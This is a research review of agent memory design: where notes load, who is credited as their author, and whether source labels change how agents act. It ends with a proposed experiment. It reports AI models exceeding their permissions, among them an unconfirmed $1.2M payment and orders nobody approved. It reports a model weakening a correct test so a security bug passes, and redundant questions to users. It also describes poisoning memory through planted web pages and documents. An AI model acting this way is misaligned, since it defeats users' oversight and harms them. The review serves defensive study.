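Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context and loads two kinds of memory. One is CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that people write for a project, such as how to run its tests. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that Claude Code delivers this file as a user message right after the system prompt. Developers who want an instruction in the system prompt itself have to pass it through a separate option every time they start the program.

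The other kind is a set of notes that Claude writes for itself, for instance about build commands or a bug it has traced. According to Anthropic's documentation from spring 2026, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, MEMORY.md, load at the start of every session. The documentation doesn't specify which role this text is given. Longer notes go into separate files, which Claude opens with its file tools when it needs them, so their text arrives as tool output.

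A note that Claude wrote can therefore change roles between sessions. Claude saves the note through a tool call in an assistant message, but when it opens the file in a later session, the text appears in a tool result, like the contents of any other file. Unless the file or the text around it identifies the author, nothing in the new session distinguishes the note from one written by a person.

The kind of file doesn't reliably show who wrote it either. Claude can draft a project's first CLAUDE.md, and users can edit Claude's notes by hand. When a user asks Claude to remember a rule, Claude adds it to CLAUDE.md according to Anthropic's help page, but to its own notes according to Anthropic's documentation.

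Researchers who build or test agents have made other choices about where to put memories, and none of the four designs described here uses an assistant message. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, puts memories about a user in the system prompt. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an agent that receives its memory in a hidden user message just before the question. The design in *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) adds general plans to the system prompt at the start of a task and appends specific hints to the error message when a step fails. PMCoder, the coding agent in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026), adds its memory to the end of the latest tool result.

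Two ways of delivering a memory can produce very different results because one never reaches the model, which has nothing to do with roles. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents nine tasks that each depended on a written rule, and ran every task four times. Claude Code obeyed the rules in 32 of 36 runs when they were in CLAUDE.md, but in only 14 when they were in AGENTS.md, a file that many other coding agents read but Claude Code doesn't load. In most of those 14 runs, the model probably did what the rules required by default.

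### Self-written notes and transcripts

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, compared two records of the same session. They had models carry out small clean-up jobs, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without checking. In a new session, the model then got an unrelated high-stakes task with a hidden problem it should have raised with the user. It had either the full transcript of the clean-up, a note it had written about the user, or no memory of the clean-up.

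In one task, a user asked for a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without a memory, but applied the configuration in all ten when it had its own note recording that the user doesn't want to confirm actions. The table shows how often the models acted without asking in 100 everyday-life scenarios.

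| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Notes had a larger effect than transcripts in most models. This experiment can't show whether that is because models gave more weight to their own summaries than to a record of what happened, since no model received a note that someone else had written. The role didn't vary either. Notes and transcripts both arrived in a user message before the task, under a heading that called them "Your memory".

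What varied was the wording. Liang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of scope. For a session H, let sc(H) be the situations in which the user's permission really applies, and for a memory m, let sc(m) be the situations it covers as written. A memory is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

which means that it covers at least one situation to which the user's permission doesn't extend. A transcript preserves the session, so sc(m) = sc(H), and an unsafe action after reading it must come from the model stretching the permission itself. A note can widen the permission before anyone reads it. A model that rated 599 of the notes judged 93% of them broader than the user's instruction.

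Breadth doesn't explain the whole difference, however. Fairly narrow notes still led to unsafe actions in 79% of cases, compared with 86% for the broadest. A note is also short and reads like a standing instruction, so it may influence an agent more than a long transcript would, whoever wrote it.

The form of a memory had an even larger effect in a coding experiment. Over ten sessions, the models repaired outdated tests for correct code. They were then given a correct test for broken code that they couldn't edit. In one case, the broken code gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. In 82% of cases with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the correct test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 1% of cases with transcripts and 3% with no memory. The transcripts contained the same repairs as the notes and had the same role, so Sonnet 5 was responding to how the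 notes presented the repairs.

### The same preference from two authors

Cahyono's study allows a comparison that comes closer to changing only the author. Cahyono tested whether models leave out important information because of something they remember about a user. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer warns that running a generator in a garage can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a memory that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, it replied, "Under an eave or awning."

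In one condition, Cahyono added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memories. In another, the model summarised a web page that contained a request to remember this preference, then wrote its own notes. Two of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, saved the preference every time. In both conditions, the memories later appeared in the system prompt under a heading that described them as things the model remembered.

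Gemini left out critical information in 64% of answers when the researcher had written the line and in 65% when the model had written it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 23% and 24%. So the models' own notes seem to have had no extra weight. The comparison isn't exact, because the models didn't always copy the line word for word and their notes also contained other material. It also covers only two models and one short preference, which has little personal style for a model to recognise.

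This result is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models were especially lenient when rating their own code patches only if the patches appeared in the assistant turn. If authorship matters mainly under the assistant marker, a self-written note in the system prompt should have no special effect. Testing the same two notes in an assistant message could have given a different result.

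The study also shows that a memory can name the wrong source. When the stranger's planted request also asked the model to leave out warnings, Gemini and DeepSeek each wrote a note recording that as the user's preference too, and then left out critical information in 93% and 84% of answers, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the request, so its answers didn't change.

### An agent's log that turns into a permission

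*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies agents that have to remember what they are allowed to do. One model, the writer, turns an organisation's messages into a memory. A second model, the executor, receives only this memory and a new request, and decides whether to act. In one example, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds the refreshments to the permission, so the executor places an order that nobody approved.

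The rate of unauthorised actions has two parts:

P(action) = P(false permission) · P(action | false permission) + P(action without a false permission).

When writers updated a structured memory step by step, 25.9% of unauthorised purchasing requests had a false permission in memory. Across all three subject areas, executors acted on such permissions 99.0% of the time. False permissions therefore account for about 25.6 percentage points of the measured rate of 26.6%. After the researchers replaced the faulty memories with correct ones, the executors took one unauthorised action in 390 trials. Swapping the executor for another model changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

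In a further experiment, the researchers added a line to the history after each request recording the executor's decision, and the writer updated the memory before the next request. The control had the same number of updates, but with neutral notices in place of the decisions. Over three rounds, writers created 171 permission records whose only source was the agent's own log, compared with 4 in the control. According to language models that examined the errors, the writers had nearly always treated an order, a refusal or a request for approval as a permission.

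These false permissions raised unauthorised actions by less than three percentage points. The larger effect was on legitimate actions, which fell to 14.3 points below the control by the third round. The drop was largest in cybersecurity tasks, where the final memories contained an average of 4.4 genuine permissions, compared with 5.8 in the control. The researchers don't know which log lines caused the loss. Writing the log back only once had no effect.

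None of the seven writers was also an executor, so no model read a log of its own decisions. The experiment varied the content of the updates, not their role, and can't show whether a model would treat a log differently if it recognised the actions as its own. It does show that a memory can lose the distinction between what an agent did and what a person allowed, much of which role markers would normally convey.

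### Labels that state the source

Role markers label individual messages, so they are lost when a model condenses several messages into a memory. The memory "The user lives in Seattle" can come from the user's own statement or from someone else's unconfirmed report. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, which measures what happens when an agent later acts on such a memory.

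The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user states a fact or decision, and that statement permits a later action such as changing the user's profile. In the other, the same claim comes from a tool, a document or an assistant's suggestion, and the user never adopts it. The later task is the same in both versions, but the agent should act only after the first.

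The researchers first gave seven models prewritten memories and varied how these described the source of a claim. Some memories contained only the claim, others mentioned the source in their wording, and some had a separate label for what the claim could authorise. The benchmark bases the label on the role of the original message. A claim from the user is "authorized", one from the assistant is "attested" and one from a tool is "unendorsed".

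| Memory | Took the forbidden action | Took the permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Bare claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Source mentioned in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Bare claim and a source label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the wording and a source label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the bare claim, the models acted about equally often whether they had permission or not, since nothing in the memory distinguished the two cases. The general warning made them more cautious in both cases. Only the separate label stopped most forbidden actions without blocking permitted ones. Mentioning the source in the sentence helped much less, even though it conveyed similar information.

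These labels had a much larger effect than the authorship labels in the code-rating study. This may be because a model can judge a patch without knowing who wrote it, but whether a user has agreed to something depends entirely on who said so, and the model can't work that out from the claim alone.

Zhan and colleagues also tested how often models lose the source when they write memories themselves. They combined seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory implied more permission than its source had given. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the claims without permission. The models omitted another 74.0%, which is safe but leaves the agent with no memory of them. Under the simplest instructions, telling the models to keep the claim raised the share of overstated memories from 21.6% to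 55.8%. Also telling them to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty lowered it to 9.9%.

Explicit labels seem to help here too. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), two models compressed notes that stated how certain a claim was. Labels helped both models keep this information, but extra length alone didn't help either model.

### Labels with and without enforcement

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested whether showing a model where a memory came from is enough. Six models each worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. They read documents, took notes on them and later handled requests such as paying an invoice. Some documents contained planted falsehoods, for example a wrong bank account for a supplier.

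In the first condition, notes did not record their source. In the second, the software labelled every note trusted or untrusted and showed the model the label. A note was untrusted if the model had written it after reading an outside document in the same session. In the third, the software also enforced the labels by keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart and asking the user to confirm before an untrusted note could lead to an action.

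The first three columns of figures show how often a planted item later caused a wrong action. The last column shows how often a model acted on an untrusted note when the labels were visible and it had no better information.

| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Acted on an untrusted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 347 of 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 275 |
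| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 19 of 196 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 145 of 214 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 197 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0 of 94 |

The tested models had written all of the untrusted notes themselves, but Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku refused to act on any of them once the label pointed to an outside source. Having written a note therefore didn't commit these models to acting on it. The labels had some effect even on Llama, which, like every other model, always chose the trusted note when both kinds were available.

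The careful models followed a label even when it was wrong. Every five sessions, the software merged notes on the same topic. In the second condition, a merged note took the lowest trust level of its parts and no longer showed their origins separately. A bank account that the user had confirmed could therefore become untrusted, and Sonnet then asked the user for it again. With no planted items present, 55 of Sonnet's 130 questions to the user were about details the user had already given.

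Enforcement also reduced the share of requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user, to 86%. This drop follows from the design, because 15 of the 105 requests were the first to depend on a genuine fact from an outside document, and each of those required one exchange with the user. When labels were shown but not enforced, the careful models' repeated questions lowered their share to between 70% and 75%.

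Motwani's planted texts were simple and the user was simulated, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well a determined attacker would do. Both this study and AuthMem-Bench show that stating a claim's source can change what an agent does even when the claim stays the same, but neither varied the role in which a finished memory reached the model.

### Evidence about the role itself

Two studies from earlier sections are related to this question but don't answer it. WhoWins always puts its memory note in a user message, and in the tests of the self-index, models recognise a message or play a guessing game rather than use a memory. The most relevant new evidence is in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026). Its motivating example is an agent that saves an unchecked guess about a customer and days later gets it back as a tool result, which makes the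 guess look like something the agent looked up.

Bronder tested a much simpler case. Claude Opus 5 had to find the colour code of an item or abstain. The conversation contained a tool result followed by an assistant message. One gave a code for the right item, and the other gave a code for an irrelevant item. In a later experiment, the user's last message contained a tool result and plain text side by side, and the user had announced both in advance. The table shows the number of trials in which the model accepted a false code.

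| Where the false code appeared | First run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | |
| Earlier assistant message | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Tool result marked as unchecked | 15 of 24 | |
| Announced tool result in the last user message | 57 of 60 | |
| Announced plain text in the last user message | 60 of 60 | |

The difference between the tool result and the assistant message is unlikely to be chance. If the two had been equally persuasive in the repeat, the probability that all seven acceptances would fall among the 24 tool-result trials is

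C(24, 7) / C(48, 7) ≈ 0.0047.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the rate for tool results halved between runs four days apart.

Taken alone, the first four rows count against a simple version of the role view. The model never adopted a claim in its own turn, even though it was more recent than the tool result. It abstained even when the code in the assistant message was correct. But the user's first message had told the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result looked like that record. The model may have ignored the assistant's sentence because it wasn't the evidence the user had asked for.

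The last two rows support this explanation. Once the user had announced both sources, plain text worked at least as well as a tool result. Anthropic's interface also places tool results inside user messages, so this compared two kinds of content within one message. Bronder didn't test an announced assistant message, the case that matters most for self-written notes. A model might well accept a code from its own earlier message if the user had told it to look there.

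The warning in the fourth row may have worked better than the table suggests. The correct code appeared nowhere else in the conversation, so the model couldn't distinguish true records from false ones. With true and false records combined, it accepted 25 of 36 ordinary records and 18 of 36 marked as unchecked, although chance could explain a difference of that size. In a separate run, the model had a tool for checking codes, used it in all 144 trials, and never gave a false answer. The role of a memory file may therefore matter much less when the agent can check the file's contents.

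Cahyono's figures also allow a comparison between roles, because a preference for simple answers appeared either as a memory in the system prompt or as a request in the user's question. Gemini left out critical information in 64% of answers with the memory and 51% with the request. The memory led to fewer omissions than the request for DeepSeek (23% compared with 36%) and GPT-6 Luna (12% compared with 26%). GLM-5.3 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed almost no difference. These figures can't isolate the effect of the role, because the wording also changed and a request in the current question is more recent. But they make it unlikely that putting such a preference in the system prompt strengthens its effect in every model.

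PMCoder chose the role for its memories after a pilot, in which memories at the end of a tool result were "more stable than a separate user-role reminder". The paper attributes this to tool-using models having learned to read the environment's replies at that point. If that is right, the advantage comes from a familiar format, as the placement view would predict, and doesn't require the model to attribute the memory to anyone.

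Moving a memory can also make it more or less noticeable. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents apply rules they have in memory to requests that don't mention them. For example, one user had remarked in passing that every public web endpoint needs a limit on requests, and later asked for a new password-reset endpoint. Their simple memory system retrieved the relevant rule in all 20 scenarios they checked, but the model often didn't act on it. Presenting the same rule more prominently closed most of the gap between the simple system and the best one on these tasks. So when a memory gains influence in a new role, the reason may be that it appears in a more visible place in the input.

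## How to test the role of a memory with its wording held fixed

To isolate the effect of the role, an experiment would load the same note under every role and keep the rest of the conversation unchanged. To separate the role, text and placement views, it would also have to vary who generated the note, who is labeled as its author and where it appears.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Role | System, user, assistant, tool |
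| Generator | The tested model, another model, a person |
| Authorship label | None, true, false |
| Position | Just before the task, or ten messages earlier |

Running every combination of these factors gives 4 · 3 · 3 · 2 = 72 versions of each scenario. WhoWins separated position, role and label in a similar way. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) also ran every combination, in a study of a note with outdated information. The note's label, date, source and position each had two settings, and the researchers averaged each feature's effect over all settings of the other three. Removing the label made models of every size rely more on the outdated note, while an exaggerated source made little difference.

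Averaging makes a large crossed design practical, because every run counts toward the estimate for every factor. But it can hide an effect that occurs in only one combination, such as when the model's own text appears in the assistant role.

The wording has to stay fixed because agents respond strongly to it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examined memory systems that rewrite what they store, and found that rewriting can remove both the source of a claim and its tentative phrasing. In a budget-approval test, agents wrongly approved requests at a rate of 38% whether a remembered figure had no source, a stated source or a forged one. Their decisions depended on how confident the claim sounded. If a model reworded the note for each role, the experiment might measure the effect of confident wording instead of the effect of the role.

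### One note in four roles

Suppose the note is "Run the tests before editing the config file", and the task is to change a timeout in that file from 30 to 60 seconds. Every version starts with the same system prompt and a message in which the user announces work on the repository. The agent then calls the `read_notes` tool.

| Role | What the call returns | Next message |
|---|---|---|
| System | "OK" | A system message with the note |
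| User | "OK" | A user message with the note |
| Assistant | "OK" | An assistant message with the note |
| Tool | The note | None |

Every version ends with a user message that contains the task. Qwen 3's chat template, for example, should accept all four versions. A tool result needs a tool call, so every version includes the call. If only the tool version had one, the call would be a second difference between that version and the others. Some differences remain, because a tool result, as Bronder points out, also has its own format and may have to appear in a fixed place.

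The same words can also mean something different in another role. A note that is an order to the model in a user message can read as advice to the user in an assistant message, and the model might ignore it for that reason alone. A second set of notes should therefore state facts, such as "In this repository, the tests run before any edit to the config file."

The authorship label "Written by you" also changes meaning with the message's role, since it refers to the model in a user message but to the user in an assistant message. "Author: the AI assistant" and "Author: a different AI model" keep the same meaning in both roles. The first label is true of the tested model's own notes and false of another model's, and the second is the reverse. The analysis should group trials by the author named in the label, because the text itself is the model's only evidence of whether the label is true.

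In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar label on open-weight models. They kept a statement and its position fixed and changed only a marker labeling its source as trusted or untrusted. A statement that competed with the correct action still lowered the models' support for that action when marked as untrusted, but only about half as much as when marked as trusted.

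If the notes have identical wording, changing the generator doesn't change the model's input. Testing the generator's effect therefore requires longer notes, which leave room for differences in style. Each generator could read the same record of an earlier session and write a paragraph containing the rule. The researchers would check that all the paragraphs call for the same action, then copy each one unchanged into all four roles.

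### Following the note and revising it

The first outcome is whether the agent follows the note. A program can determine this by checking whether the first test run comes before the first edit to the config file in the tool calls. A careful agent might run the tests first anyway, so half the scenarios should use the opposite note, and each scenario should also run once without a note. Trials in which the agent asks a question instead of acting should count as not following the note, because excluding them could hide a difference between roles.

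The second outcome is whether the agent revises the note when evidence contradicts it. After receiving the task but before its first action, the agent would read a project file explaining that the tests fail until the config file contains the new timeout. It should then edit the config file first. A matching version with an irrelevant project file would show how often the agent drops the note for other reasons. Counting revisions only among agents that had already followed the note would be a mistake, because the scenarios in which they followed it would differ between roles.

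Researchers should score what the agent does, not whether it calls the note outdated, because a model can retrieve updated evidence without acting on it. *STALE* (2026) found that this happened often in its 400 scenarios, which test whether models revise stored beliefs after new information arrives. The best model scored 55.2% overall.

The other conditions should stay the same in every trial. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* used a fresh session for each question, included the memory exactly once in every request, prevented the agent from changing it, and switched off automatic shortening of long conversations. The audit varied the memory's contents, but the same precautions would suit an experiment that varies its role.

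### The role effect and the ownership effect

Let p(r, g) be the share of trials in which the agent follows a note in role r by generator g. The role effect for that generator's text is

R(g) = p(assistant, g) − p(user, g),

and the ownership effect is the difference between the role effects for own text and foreign text:

O = R(own) − R(foreign).

The figures in this example are invented.

| Generator | Assistant | User | Role effect |
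|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model (own text) | 78% | 66% | 12 points |
| Another model (foreign text) | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The ownership effect here is 12 − 5 = 7 points. In the assistant role alone, own text has an advantage of 78 − 70 = 8 points, but part of this could come from the wording, since the two notes are different texts. In the user role, the advantage is 66 − 65 = 1 point. Subtracting this from the 8 points gives the same 7 and removes any benefit of the wording that is the same in both roles.

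The subtraction doesn't remove a benefit that depends on the role, such as one model's notes might have if they read more naturally as assistant messages. Liao and colleagues treat a similar difference of differences as secondary evidence because it compares different statements. Testing a second model would help, with each model reading its own notes and the other's, so that every note is written by one of the tested models and foreign to the other. If both models showed an ownership effect, the peculiarities of one set of notes couldn't explain it.

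The same formulas apply to revision, but with the opposite expected signs, because a model that treats a note as binding should revise it less often.

### What the three views predict

In their simplest forms, the views make these predictions about following the note:

| View | Role effect | Ownership effect |
|---|---|---|
| The role marker decides | Positive, and equal for own and foreign text | Zero |
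| The text decides | Zero | Zero, because own text has the same advantage in every role |
| Placement and habits explain the effects | Positive or negative, depending on position, message boundaries and training | Zero |

For revision, the role view predicts a negative role effect, and the other predictions stay the same.

A clearly positive ownership effect would count against the simple form of all three views. It would fit the compromise that the ratings of code patches suggest, in which marker and style together must point to the model itself. The invented figures have this pattern.

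If the ownership effect is zero, other comparisons have to distinguish between the views. The text view predicts that models follow their own notes at a different rate from notes they didn't write, even when both appear in the user role. Varying the note's position tests the placement view, which gains support if the role effect disappears or changes sign when the note moves.

The labels can help distinguish a trained habit from a judgement about authorship. If the assistant marker only sets a default author, as the latitude experiment suggested, "Author: a different AI model" should shrink the role effect more than "Author: the AI assistant" does. There is no reason to expect this difference if the model has only learned a habit tied to the marker. But if neither the labels nor the position matter, this experiment can't distinguish a habit from a strict role view, because both predict the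 same behaviour.

A model could follow the user's note more often just because user messages rank higher, even if it takes the assistant's note to be its own. This complicates the role view's prediction. The ownership effect largely avoids the problem because own and foreign notes in the same role have the same rank. Comparing the assistant and tool roles also helps for models trained on OpenAI's Model Spec, which normally ranks the two equally.

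### How many trials the experiment needs

Suppose the true rates are 60% in the user role and 65% in the assistant role. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96. If each role gets different scenarios, the number of trials per role is

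n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.65 · 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)²

n = 7.84 · 0.4675 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470.

Running each scenario in both roles can greatly reduce this number, because only pairs with different outcomes carry information about the effect. If 15% of pairs differ, a gain of 5 points means that the agent follows the note only in the assistant role in 10% of pairs, and only in the user role in 5%. The number of paired scenarios is then

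n = (1.96 · √0.15 + 0.84 · √(0.15 − 0.05²))² / 0.05²

n = (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470.

A pilot would have to check the assumed 15%. If the outcomes in the two roles were independent, 0.60 · 0.35 + 0.40 · 0.65 = 47% of pairs would differ, and the formula would again give about 1,470. Pairing therefore helps only if the agent is much more likely to follow the note in some scenarios than in others.

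The share could also be much lower than 15%. When Liao and colleagues changed only the source marker, the agent's action changed in 5.4% of pairs if the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% if it supported that action. If 5.4% of pairs differ, the net effect can't exceed 5.4 points, and detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 1,060 pairs.

The ownership effect requires more trials because it combines four uncertain rates. With the invented figures and separate scenarios, detecting 7 points takes

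n = 7.84 · (0.78 · 0.22 + 0.66 · 0.34 + 0.70 · 0.30 + 0.65 · 0.35) / 0.07² ≈ 1,330

trials in each of the four combinations, or about 5,300 in total. Detecting 5 points would take about 10,500.

Repeated runs of one scenario tend to have similar outcomes, so they don't count as new scenarios. Laddha and colleagues therefore resampled whole scenarios when they estimated uncertainty. Running all 72 versions of each of 470 scenarios takes 33,840 conversations per model for each outcome. This is feasible with open-weight models, as the scale of WhoWins shows.

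### Combinations that chat templates rule out

Some templates reject a late system message and produce an error. Four of the templates that Li and colleagues tested drop it instead, so the experiment could run without the note and nobody would notice. Laddha and colleagues checked every request in advance and blocked any message that the model's format would drop, rename or reject.

For models with such templates, the experiment has to leave out the late system note and compare the system role only near the start. Some templates also insert a default system message there, which a system note would replace. Researchers can avoid this difference by using the same explicit system prompt in every version and adding the note to it in the system version. They can still measure the role and ownership effects without a late system note, because those need only the user and assistant roles.

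A tool result can't open a conversation, because a call has to come first. An assistant message can open one in many templates, but conversations rarely begin that way, so the model might react to the unusual opening. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Ministral 3 formats couldn't produce the version of Li and colleagues' test that puts the tested message first. The control is to start every version with a user message, as the config file example does.

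Claude's interface is more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a system message with text must normally follow a user turn, and it must either precede an assistant turn or end the message list. It can't come first in the list or between a tool call and its result. A system note therefore can't come directly before a user message with the task. Anthropic's *Create a Message* adds that the interface combines consecutive turns with the same role, so in the earlier layout it would merge a user note with the task but keep an assistant note separate. WhoWins found that such a change in message boundaries can reverse which instruction the model follows.

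On Claude, a user note and an assistant note can't each have their own turn between the same neighbours. Those neighbours couldn't be user or assistant turns, and a system message can't follow an ordinary assistant turn. Researchers can instead keep four pieces of text in the same order: the user's opening, the note, the assistant's reply "Waiting for the task", and the task. A user note then shares a turn with the opening, and an assistant note shares one with the reply. The interface also accepts a system note in the same position, or a tool call and its result. The reply could still make the assistant seem to accept a user's note, so researchers should test its effect on open-weight models by running versions with and without it.

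Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message right after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it, so on these models the system note should follow an ordinary user message. With recent Claude models, researchers also can't record one conversation with Claude's reasoning and then move the note to another role, because Anthropic's check on thinking blocks would detect the change. Each version has to start as a new conversation without copied reasoning.

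A model may detect that someone inserted the note into its turn. If it does so because of foreign wording, this is part of the ownership effect. But it may also detect the insertion because the note doesn't fit the conversation, which could happen with its own text too. Researchers should therefore insert the model's own notes and foreign notes at the same point, by the same procedure. They could then use a separate copy of each conversation to ask the model who wrote the note, so that the question can't affect the task. They should keep trials in which the model detects an insertion and report the detection rates alongside the effects, because excluding these trials would probably remove more foreign notes than own notes and distort the comparison.
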